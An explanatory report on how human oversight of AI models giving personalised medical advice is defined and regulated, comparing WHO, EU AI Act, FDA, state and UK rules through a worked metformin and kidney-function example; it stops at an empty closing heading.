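# Human Oversight of Multimodal Language Models That Give Personalised Medical Advice

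## What personalised medical advice from an AI model is

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to write a reply to whatever a user types. A multimodal language model also takes in images, audio, records or sensor data. People give these models their symptoms, test results and photographs, and get back a likely diagnosis or a treatment suggestion for their own situation. Doctors consult the same kind of model about their patients. Human oversight of such advice means that a person checks it and has the power to change or stop it. Regulators, medical bodies and companies mostly agree that there should be some oversight, but they disagree about who should check the advice, when, and with what authority. Some of that disagreement comes from using the same words for different arrangements.

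### What goes in and what comes out

Older medical software usually did one job on one kind of data, such as looking for pneumonia on chest X-rays. *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Scott, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer models as task-agnostic, meaning that one model learns shared representations of different data types and, with a suitable prompt, may perform a task that is new to it. The user can also add details or ask follow-up questions in conversation. This flexibility makes the models hard to test, because a good score on one task doesn't guarantee a good score on a similar one.

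OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets US users connect their hospital records and the data from their phones and watches. The chatbot can then draw on their medications, lab results, recent visits, sleep and activity. It can compare a new result with earlier ones, or summarise what has changed since the last appointment. Xie, Liu and Liu argue in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* that products like this differ in kind from a chatbot that answers isolated questions, because they build a continuing account of the person's health, with priorities and possible next steps.

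In an invented example, a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes takes 1,000 mg of metformin, the most common diabetes drug, twice a day. She photographs a printed kidney test and a wound on the sole of her foot, uploads both, and asks whether she should change her dose. The printout shows an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) of 38. The eGFR measures how much blood the kidneys filter each minute, and is about 90 or more in a healthy young adult.

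Metformin leaves the body through the kidneys. If the kidneys work poorly, the drug can build up and raise the risk of lactic acidosis, a rare and often fatal excess of acid in the blood. The FDA-approved US label therefore sets limits by eGFR. Nobody with an eGFR below 30 should take the drug, including patients already on it. Doctors should not start a new patient on it at an eGFR between 30 and 45. If the eGFR of someone already taking it falls below 45, the doctor should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing. Doctors should also measure eGFR at least once a year, and more often in older patients.

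At a filtration rate of 38, the American label leaves this patient's question to a doctor's judgement. The European label caps the daily dose at 1,000 mg, half of what she takes, for filtration rates between 30 and 44.

A model could state all of this correctly and still advise her badly. One reading cannot show whether her kidneys have worked at this level for years or got worse last week, and an infection or dehydration can cause a sudden drop. The wound, which she did not ask about, may well be more urgent. Foot ulcers in people with diabetes can become infected and lead to amputation, and under the US label doctors should stop metformin if a patient develops sepsis. A reply that dealt only with the dose would make an error of omission by leaving out an action she needed.

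### How many people use them

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, which found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports another Pew study, which found that 49% of adults had ever used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. Together, the two surveys suggest that roughly two in three chatbot users ask them about health.

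Most of those questions can be asked without sharing personal data, but many include it. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by a US health policy organisation, found that 13% of all adults had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, to get an explanation or advice about their own health. Some people use a chatbot in place of a doctor they cannot reach. Among people who use AI for health, 19% gave the cost of seeing a professional as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular doctor or could not get an appointment.

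The worldwide figures are larger but less precise. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* reported in January 2026 that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. By July, OpenAI gave a figure of more than 300 million. Both totals include questions about recipes and exercise as well as medical questions, so they don't show how many people receive a diagnosis.

Clinicians (licensed health professionals such as doctors, nurse practitioners and pharmacists) use AI mostly for reading and paperwork. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 US physicians. Its best-known figure, 81%, counts any awareness or use of AI in the practice. This includes the 72% who had built at least one application into their work and the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. The most common application was summarising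 research and care standards, at 39%. Two others are closer to advice about a particular patient. In the survey, 19% of physicians used AI to draft replies to patients' messages, up from 9% in 2024, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12%. The survey covered AI of every kind, so language models account for only part of that 17%.

### Three routes to the patient

The same answer about metformin can reach the 68-year-old by different routes, and the route determines who can catch a mistake.

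A model can advise a patient's doctor. For example, the doctor might look at a kidney test result, ask the model about the dose, and read its reply before deciding. The doctor weighs that reply alongside the examination and what they already know about the patient, who may never learn that a model was involved. A model can also influence the doctor without recommending anything. If it summarises the patient's chart and omits last year's eGFR, that omission will affect what the doctor recommends.

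A model can also write the advice itself and leave its release to a clinician, as with draft replies to patients' messages. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tried a fuller version at Google with actors as patients. The model interviewed the patient and drafted a diagnosis and plan, which a doctor could edit and had to authorise. Clinician approval is a rule that a clinician must authorise each piece of advice before the patient receives it, and the reviewing clinician is the person who checks the advice. Unlike a doctor who consults a tool, the reviewing clinician starts from a finished text and may never have spoken to the patient.

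A model can also give autonomous advice, which is individual medical advice that reaches a patient without a clinician approving that case. Examples include ChatGPT's health feature and the health coach for Fitbit watch users, which runs on Google's Gemini model. OpenAI says its product supports professional care and does not replace it, and urges people to discuss medical decisions with their own clinician. In the KFF poll, however, 42% of those who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a health professional, nor did 58% of those who had asked about their mental health.

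The routes also overlap. A patient may get an answer at home and bring it to an appointment, where, as Xie and colleagues point out, the doctor sees only what the patient chooses to show. In the American Medical Association survey, 30% of physicians believed that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so.

### What counts as individual medical advice

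A rule that a clinician must approve medical advice needs a line between advice and everything else a model might write. Vedadi and colleagues had to draw one, because their system was supposed to interview patients without giving any. They count either of two things as individual medical advice:

- a diagnosis tailored to the person's situation, which rests on an interpretation of that person's symptoms, medical history or test results;
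- a recommendation for management tailored to the person's needs and health goals, whether it concerns treatment, medication, lifestyle, tests, referrals or some other intervention.

Either is enough, whatever the risk, so the definition is wider than it looks. One of OpenAI's illustrations of its health feature shows the chatbot recommending a brisk 25-minute walk after dinner, based on the user's recent activity and a missed workout. This is a lifestyle change tailored to one person's health goals, so it falls under the definition just as a change of metformin dose does. Xie and colleagues instead sort the functions of these products by risk, with fitness coaching and preparation for appointments at the low end, and medication advice and diagnostic interpretation higher up. The definition identifies the kind of act, but someone still has to decide how much checking each act deserves.

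Even trained people disagree about what counts as advice. Vedadi and colleagues had three medical students label 1,309 turns from 100 dialogues between an earlier version of the model and actors, on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely" advice. The three agreed 80% of the time. A medical interview consists largely of plain questions ("when did the pain start?") that nobody would argue about, so the disagreement is probably concentrated in the turns that matter. Two remarks from the main study show why such turns are hard to label. The model suggested to one patient, who had just given a blood pressure reading, that a more detailed log of readings would help. A nurse practitioner explained to another patient what the "complete mole" in her pathology report meant, and added that someone should be monitoring her hormone level. The evaluator rated neither as definitely advice,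 although the definition, read strictly, covers both, since each recommends a test to a particular person.

The metformin case can be varied to find the edges.

A general fact about a drug is medical information, not personalised medical advice. Suppose someone asks how metformin and the kidneys are related, and the model answers that patients with an eGFR below 30 should not take metformin. That answer doesn't depend on who is asking, and it could appear in a leaflet.

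Now the user has uploaded a blood test showing an eGFR of 28 and asks what it means for her tablets, and the model replies with the same sentence. It makes more sense to count this reply as individual advice, though a developer might say that the model has still only stated a fact. The model selected that fact by interpreting her result, and the only conclusion she can draw from it is to stop the drug. A workable test is whether the reply would have been different if her data had been different. With an eGFR of 90, she would presumably have read something reassuring. Auditors can't apply this test by reading the reply alone, so they need the upload as well.

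*How urgently to seek care.* "Have a doctor look at that foot today" contains no diagnosis or treatment, but it is a referral tailored to one person, so it meets the second part of the definition. It would probably have scored below the top mark on the students' rating scale, which required a named diagnosis, investigation or treatment plan. Yet it may be the most important sentence in the exchange for the patient. It is also the worst one to delay, because a warning that waits for a doctor's approval can arrive too late. A rule requiring clinician approval for all individual advice would therefore need an exception for emergencies, or a fast way to pass the case to a human. A general warning to call an ambulance for chest pain would not need approval under such a rule, because it applies to everyone.

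A reminder to take a prescribed drug is not new advice as long as the prescription still stands, because the model only repeats what a clinician has already recommended. But the model's information may be out of date. OpenAI warns its users that a medication may remain listed in their connected records after they have stopped taking it. If the 68-year-old's doctor stops her metformin on Monday and the reminder still arrives on Tuesday, the software is in effect recommending a drug against her doctor's decision. And if she responds to a reminder by asking whether to take two tablets because she forgot last night's, the model's answer is clearly individual advice.

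A hypothetical question counts as a request for personalised medical advice if its details describe a real person who will act on the reply, which can't be determined from the wording alone. A pharmacy student might type "Suppose a woman of 68 on metformin had an eGFR of 38. Should she lower her dose?", but so might the patient herself, perhaps because the chatbot had declined to answer her direct question. If the user has connected records that match the woman described, it is sensible to treat the question as the user's own. Without such a match there is no clear answer, because treating every detailed hypothetical as a patient's question would obstruct students and clinicians, while treating none that way would let anyone avoid the rule by adding the word "suppose". A daughter's question about her mother is easier to classify, because the advice concerns a real person even though that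 person is not the one typing.

Doctors draw the line in a slightly different place from the definition. In the American Medical Association survey, 68% were content for patients to ask AI about medications and side effects at least sometimes, while 49% would never or rarely want patients to use it to interpret pathology results. They seem to worry more about interpretation than about subject matter. The 68-year-old asks about a drug, but somebody has to interpret the test result in the message before answering.

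### Overseeing a case and overseeing a system

Oversight can cover a single case, as when a doctor reads the model's draft reply to this patient, looks at her photographs and adds a same-day appointment for the foot. It can also cover the whole system, as when a team reviews several thousand replies, finds that the model tends to ignore wounds when the user asks about something else, and switches off photo uploads until the fault is fixed. The team might work for the developer, which builds the model or product, or for the deployer, the hospital or telehealth firm that uses it with patients. A regulator can do some of the same work from outside.

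The two do not replace each other. A hospital may know that its model gets 2% of doses wrong without knowing whether a particular patient's dose is wrong. A doctor who corrects the same misread lab value every morning protects those patients, but the fault stays in place unless somebody counts the corrections. Scott and colleagues propose that health services track how often humans correct what a model has written and use that figure as a running measure of the tool's quality.

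Oversight also happens at different times. Before launch there are no patients, so overseers can examine only the system itself. OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians who write realistic health scenarios and specify what a good reply to each should contain. Physicians also tried the health feature extensively before its release. For tools that influence diagnosis or treatment, Scott and colleagues suggest running clinical trials on a frozen version of the model. They also note that a generative model can behave differently after an unannounced update, in which case the trial results no longer apply to the model in use.

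Clinician approval comes later, after the model drafts its advice and before the patient sees it. No other kind of human check guarantees that a clinician has looked at that particular advice first, but waiting for approval delays the advice.

Other arrangements work during the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, which assigns every conversation to a general practitioner. The doctor must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India, passes those it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Handing a case from the model to a clinician or to emergency care is called escalation. Some products also have a second model that checks the conversation for signs of danger. It may be useful, but it becomes part of human oversight only when it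 brings in a human. Live supervision requires clinicians to be available whenever patients are typing, which limits how many patients a service can take.

After-the-fact review means checking all cases, or a sample of them, after the advice has been given. It mainly helps future patients. Scott and colleagues propose that health services set acceptable limits for a tool's accuracy and monitor adverse events and deaths. A late check can also help the patient whose case is reviewed if the harm develops slowly enough. If the model wrongly told the 68-year-old to stay on her full dose of metformin, a reviewer who noticed two days later could probably still correct the advice in time, but the same delay could be too long for an infected foot.

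## What present rules require of human oversight

Most current rules govern how a company designs a tool and what it claims the tool is for. Few require a particular clinician to check a particular piece of advice before the patient reads it, and those few are American state laws with a narrow scope. A company can therefore comply fully without anyone checking the reply the 68-year-old receives about her metformin.

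The United States and the EU both start from medical-device law, but they treat a clinician's involvement differently. In the US, software can be exempt from device rules if it leaves the decision to a clinician. The EU normally regulates software that informs a clinician's decision as a medical device, and its maker will have to design it so that people can oversee it.

### The World Health Organization's guidance

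WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) is non-binding advice to governments on what WHO calls large multi-modal models. It builds on six principles that WHO issued in 2021, two of which concern oversight. In the 2021 text, protecting autonomy means that humans stay in control of medical decisions. Fostering responsibility includes what WHO called "human warranty", in which developers and health services set up points of human supervision before and after the algorithm does its work, and clinicians and patients help evaluate it.

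WHO's 2024 recommendations mostly concern the system rather than individual cases. WHO wants governments to assign a regulator to assess and approve models meant for health care. Once a model is widely used, independent auditors should examine its effects and publish their findings, broken down by users' age, race or disability. WHO thinks technology companies' voluntary commitments could reduce several risks in the short term, but does not accept them as an alternative to government oversight.

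WHO lists different risks for clinicians and patients. Those for diagnosis and clinical care include automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the gradual loss of professional skill. Those for use by patients are false statements, manipulation, loss of privacy, less contact with clinicians, and care delivered outside the health system. Automation bias is missing from the patients' list, which is odd because a patient alone has less to check a fluent answer against than a doctor has. Care outside the health system is the hardest of these risks to supervise, because no clinician takes part and any human check has to come from the developer or a regulator.

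### How a medical model comes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a detailed article on human oversight, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. The usual way for a medical model to qualify is to be a medical device that device law requires an outside body to assess before sale. A model counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment.

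Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment nearly always meets both conditions. The EU's device regulation puts it in class IIa or higher, and these classes all require an outside assessment. The class rises to IIb if a decision based on the software could cause serious harm, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible damage. A program that reads the 68-year-old's chart and suggests a metformin dose to her doctor would therefore be high-risk, even though the doctor makes the final decision.

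All this depends on what the maker intends, which regulators infer from the maker's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. The regulation's preamble excludes general-purpose software, even when a hospital uses it, and software for lifestyle and well-being. So a general chatbot can answer the same metformin question without becoming a medical device if its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment.

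A disclaimer may not keep a general model outside the rules, though. If a company advertised its chatbot as a way to find out whether a dose is safe, a disclaimer in the terms of use would be poor evidence of what it intended. A hospital can also bring a general model under the rules by giving it a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, any organisation that does this takes on the duties of a "provider", the Act's word for the developer.

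If a chatbot falls outside the human oversight rules, no human has to check what it tells patients. Its developer still has one duty to users, which is to make sure they know they are dealing with an AI system. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that this year's postponements do not apply to that duty.

### What the overseer must be able to do

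Article 14 of the Act begins with design. The developer must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour;
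- remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives recommendations for a human to act on;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools for interpretation exist;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

These abilities are not equally useful in a consulting room. For a doctor reading a suggested dose of metformin, understanding the system's limits could mean knowing that the model was given only the latest eGFR and not the trend. She can easily override the suggestion by writing a different dose. A stop button does little for her because the text is already on the screen, but it matters a great deal to a hospital whose model is chatting with hundreds of patients at once.

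Article 14's item on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, is its weakest. The developer only has to enable overseers to stay aware of this tendency, and a doctor who is aware of it may still accept a wrong dose at the end of a long clinic. The list also omits the ability to detect errors in individual cases, so a reviewer who has every power in Article 14 can still fail to protect patients by not recognising which replies to override.

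Article 26 requires the deployer, for instance a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend use. The Act doesn't require the overseer of a medical system to be a doctor, or anyone to approve each output before it takes effect. A hospital could assign one trained pharmacist to monitor a service and step in when needed, if that suited the risk and followed the developer's instructions.

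The duty to assign human overseers is hard to apply when a patient uses a medical chatbot at home. A person who uses AI for a private, non-professional purpose is not a deployer under the Act, and there may be no hospital to fill that role. The company that runs the service might count as the deployer of its own product, and would then have to assign overseers. Either way, Article 14 would require the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it, but this is of limited use if nobody is assigned to do so.

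### When the European duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force by the end of July, delayed the high-risk duties for many systems. According to the European Parliament, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI that comes under the EU's product-safety laws. Medical devices are in the second group, so their date has moved back by a year. Systems for triaging emergency patients are on the Act's separate list of stand-alone uses, so the earlier date applies to them.

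The delay could have turned into something close to an exemption. According to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary from a Portuguese innovation institute, Parliament's March 2026 position would have moved products such as medical devices from section A of the Act's first annex to section B. Most of the Act, including the articles on oversight, does not apply directly to products in section B, so lawmakers would have had to write similar duties into device law later. The Commission had proposed the same move for medical devices in December 2025, in a separate bill.

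The final Omnibus kept section A. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note from the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, gives August 2028 as the date for products in that section. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) lists a special case for machinery and a new relief mechanism for particular sectors. Medical devices therefore seem set to come under Article 14 in August 2028, unless the relief mechanism or a change to device law exempts them first.

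Even then, the duties will not apply to every model. They generally apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the date that applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Developers update language models often, so whether the duties apply to a model may depend on which updates count as significant.

### The American exemption for decision support

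In December 2016 the US Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers no longer need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's non-binding guidance on how it interprets that law. Software is excluded only if it meets four criteria, which concern the data that goes in, the information the software uses, the person it advises, and that person's ability to check the advice.

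The criterion on data matters most for a multimodal model. To be exempt, the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body. The FDA counts X-rays, scans and dermatologists' photographs as medical images, along with ordinary pictures that software analyses for a medical purpose. A model that assesses the photograph of the 68-year-old's foot is therefore not exempt, even if it reports only to her doctor.

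The rules are more lenient about numbers. A single blood pressure reading from a clinic visit generally does not count as a pattern, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor do. An eGFR that a laboratory has already calculated should pass, because the laboratory's instrument processed the signal. The law does not fit this case neatly, however, because the patient photographed the printout and a chatbot accepts both of her pictures through the same button. The FDA allows products to combine exempt functions with device functions, and it considers the functions separately.

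The software must also use medical information, either about the patient or general. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), gives examples such as symptoms, certain test results, discharge summaries, textbooks, clinical guidelines and approved drug labels. Well-understood and accepted sources must support the information's relevance to care. In one of the presentation's examples, a tool that proposes a diagnosis for a radiology report fails this requirement because nobody can trace the information it uses to such sources. This looks like an obstacle for a general language model, which learned from a huge amount of text and can't always show where a statement came from. A developer might get round it by making the model answer only from named guidelines and drug labels.

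The next condition is that the recommendations go to a health care professional. The FDA defines the term broadly enough to include pharmacists, licensed practical nurses, clinical social workers and technologists, but not patients or their carers. Software that tells the 68-year-old directly what to do about her metformin therefore cannot use this exemption, even if it explains its recommendations well. The FDA's other policies still apply to it, including some under which the agency chooses not to enforce device rules against functions it considers low-risk.

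On paper, this gives patients stronger protection than doctors. In practice, a consumer product may still avoid device law, because in the US too a product is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical use. A separate exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also relaxed its policy on wellness products in January 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), the agency does not plan to focus on products that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen saturation, as long as they meet certain conditions.

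### What independent review means

The remaining criterion provides for human oversight in American law by requiring that the maker intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient. To help makers meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that they state who the product is for and what information it needs. It also recommends that they describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm, what data they used and how the tool performed in clinical validation. Under the same recommendations, the output should give the relevant facts about the patient and identify what is not known.

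For the metformin question, a good output would include the eGFR of 38, the date of the test, the relevant passage of the drug label and a note that the record contains no earlier reading. The doctor could then review the basis for the recommendation, which she could not do from "reduce to 1,000 mg" alone, and order another test before she decides.

Faruq and Deoras explain that the FDA also considers how automated the software is and how quickly the professional must act. They link both to automation bias, which can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to neglect something because no prompt appeared (an error of omission). They say the bias gets worse in an emergency because there is too little time to consider other information. The FDA therefore still treats software that analyses a patient's record and raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis as a device.

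This criterion concerns what the maker intends and provides. The law doesn't require the doctor to look at anything the maker provides. She could accept every suggestion for a year without opening a single source, and the software would still be exempt. The FDA partly addresses this problem by considering time pressure and automation, but it asks only whether review is feasible in the setting for which the maker designed the tool.

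Congress gave the health secretary the power to withdraw the exemption from a software function that is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. The secretary must first give notice and take public comments.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought some of its conditions had no basis in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency did not ask for public comment before making the revisions, which is unusual for changes of this size.

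The largest change concerns software that gives a single answer. The FDA had held that a tool offering one specific diagnosis or treatment directs the clinician's judgement, whereas a list of options supports it. The agency still reads the law that way, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules against a tool that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the tool meets the other criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes such software as potentially a non-device. Faruq and Deoras are more precise in saying that the software fails the criterion and the FDA chooses not to act. This matters to hospitals buying the software, because the agency can reverse a policy of non-enforcement far more easily than Congress can change a statute.

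*FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) notes that the guidance does not define "clinically appropriate". The metformin case shows why a definition would help. If the patient's eGFR is 28, the American label rules the drug out, so there is a strong case for leniency towards a tool that simply tells her doctor to stop it. If it is 38, the label leaves the doctor to weigh benefits and risks, so more than one course is reasonable and a tool that offers only one should not qualify. However, the maker has to decide in advance whether its software will give one answer or several, and the software has to distinguish the two situations correctly, because a mistake there would itself be a medical error.

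The FDA also moved the question of urgency. In 2022, software that supported time-critical decisions failed the criterion on recommendations outright. Urgency now counts when the agency judges whether independent review is possible. Cooley notes a softer line on risk scores as well. The examples that Faruq and Deoras give show where the limits now fall:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Still a device under FDA oversight |
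|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Drafts a report, with a diagnosis, from a radiologist's own findings | Also analyses the image |
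| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one course of care | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |

In several of the lenient examples, including the radiology report, a treatment plan for cognitive impairment and a list of possible diagnoses, the FDA describes an output that a clinician should review, revise and finalise. This is close to clinician approval, but it appears only in examples within non-binding guidance, and the FDA doesn't explain what a proper review consists of. For the radiology report, the FDA also assumes that the radiologist has already looked at the scan and formed an opinion, so the radiologist does more than sign off a machine's reading.

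### What doctors want from the next set of rules

The January guidance covers software that can fall outside device law. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper and a request for comments on generative AI that is regulated as a medical device. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Its 26 questions cover subjects including risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) finds some overlap with the decision-support guidance, such as the idea that software should support a professional's judgement and leave its reasons open to review. The FDA also asks whether AI agents, which carry out several steps by themselves and use outside tools, need extra oversight because humans have fewer chances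 to check them.

Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that functions aimed at patients may need stronger controls because patients may not spot errors. If the FDA adopted that view, the product itself would have to guard against errors when no clinician is present to catch them.

The FDA (2026) accepted comments until 19 October. The American Medical Association (AMA) sent its comments on 16 October, according to Targeted News Service, and summed up its proposals as a call for "risk-based oversight" that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Under this approach, a tool that suggests doses would face closer scrutiny than one that sorts messages.

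Other submissions concerned who should bear responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals are pressing the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. This is a reasonable point about systems, because a developer can run thousands of test cases and find that a model misreads one lab result in fifty, which a family doctor has no way to discover.

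It is harder to say which company they mean. Many medical products run on a general model that another firm built. The FDA is considering a voluntary scheme in which the model's developer would file confidential information about it with the agency. By the account in Applied Clinical Trials, filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the company selling the device would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. A dose-checking start-up would then answer to the FDA for the behaviour of a model that it did not train and may not be able to inspect. (Whether a doctor or a company pays a harmed patient is a separate matter of liability law.)

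The doctors' request is slightly at odds with what they say about their own role. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies under which AI should assist and never make decisions autonomously, with physician oversight essential whenever AI is used in patient care. Doctors would thus keep authority over each case, while developers would be accountable for the system. This division is workable for a fault that shows up only across many patients. It works less well when the model suggests a plainly wrong dose and the doctor approves it, because each side can then say the other was responsible.

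The AMA has also targeted products that escape device law through their stated purpose. Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026) describes proposals from April that would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and any clinician oversight, and would forbid companies to present them as licensed clinicians. The FDA would review a chatbot when its output functions as clinical care rather than general information. Because this test depends on what the product does, a company could not avoid review by adding a disclaimer. Someone would also have to distinguish information from individual advice, and even trained people disagree on where the line falls.

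### State laws that depend on a clinician's review

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, is the clearest American example of a rule that depends on whether a clinician has read the AI's text. Clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a notice that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the top of an email and stay visible throughout an online chat. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills.

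California lets a clinic choose between having a clinician review an AI-drafted message and sending it with a notice, so clinician approval is not required. A patient who gets a message without a notice can't tell whether a doctor wrote it or only glanced at the AI's draft. The law also covers only health care organisations, which excludes a technology company whose chatbot answers the public directly.

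Illinois went further by requiring professional approval, though only in mental health care. An August 2025 law bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients. A licensed professional may use AI for support, but must review and approve any therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans it generates.

Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI to help with a diagnosis or a course of treatment to review all the records the AI creates, in line with standards from the state's medical board. They must also tell patients about the AI. The law covers every branch of medicine, but reviewing records is not quite the same as reviewing advice before it reaches the patient.

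Some American rules on human judgement in AI apply to insurers instead. In AMA's *The states are stepping up on health AI regulation*, a policy specialist describes a memo, issued as guidance and not formal law, under which health plans that use AI to help decide coverage must consider the patient's medical history and the physician's recommendations. Since 2025, California has allowed only licensed clinicians to deny coverage on grounds of medical necessity. A Californian whose insurer refuses to pay for a foot scan on those grounds is therefore entitled to a human decision, but no comparable rule applies if a general chatbot tells her that she doesn't need the scan.

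### The United Kingdom

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also starts from the intended purpose. In a 2023 statement on large language models, it said that a model offered only for general purposes is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model a company develops for a medical purpose, or adapts or directs towards one, probably is. The developer's claims count here too, so advertising a product for diagnosis brings it within the rules.

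British device regulations have no counterpart to Article 14's list of abilities. However, in 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which comes closer than that list to testing whether oversight works. Under that principle, when a human is part of the process, developers should focus on how well the human and the model perform together rather than on the model alone. By that measure, a supervising doctor would not improve on a model that is right 95% of the time unless the doctor caught some of the other 5%. The principles are not binding. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in health care.

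### How the texts compare

| Text | Who oversees | When | What the text provides for |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO guidance | Regulators and independent auditors, with clinicians and patients | Before approval and after release | Approval and published audits; not binding |
| EU AI Act | People whom the deployer assigns | While the system is in use | Ability to understand, interpret, override and stop |
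| US decision-support exemption | Any licensed health professional | Before a decision about a patient | Means of reviewing the basis for the advice |
| California, AI-written messages | A licensed or certified provider | Before the message goes out | Review, or else a notice to the patient |
| Illinois, therapy | A licensed professional | Before anyone uses the recommendation or plan | Review and approval |
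| Texas, diagnosis and treatment | The practitioner using the AI | Not fixed | Review of all records the AI creates |
| UK device rules | Nobody in particular | Not fixed | No specific power of oversight |

The rules differ most on autonomous advice. Illinois forbids it in therapy. The American exemption excludes it, so a product that gives it falls under the ordinary device rules, though a general chatbot may avoid those. In the EU, a product will have to allow for oversight only if it openly claims to diagnose. Two chatbots could therefore give the 68-year-old identical advice but be subject to different duties, and she would probably not know which kind she was using.

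None of these texts sets a minimum time for reviewing a case, a limit on how many cases one clinician may supervise, or a share of errors that a reviewer must catch. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate the system is, but not how accurate the people checking it are. Its one numerical rule on human checking applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. European lawmakers could evidently have written a similar staffing rule for medicine, but they did not.

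There are decent reasons not to set a minimum review time. A message about a mild rash needs less time than a change of chemotherapy, and a fixed minimum could delay urgent advice or encourage clinicians to simply wait until the time is up. But without a minimum, words such as "review" can be interpreted very loosely. A Californian doctor who approves 200 drafts in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each. Under the statute, that may still count as reading and reviewing them, in which case the clinic can omit the notice telling patients that a machine wrote the message.

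## Clinician approval before advice reaches the patient

Current laws set no minimum time for a clinician's review, and only experiments can show whether approval protects patients. In 2025, Vedadi and colleagues built g-AMIE, a Google research system designed around clinician approval, and tested it with actors playing patients.

Clinician approval requires the model to hold back its advice until a clinician has seen it, which is difficult when patients keep asking for it. The clinician needs to see enough of the case to judge the draft advice, and must be free to rewrite it or refuse to send it.

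### How doctors supervise other clinicians

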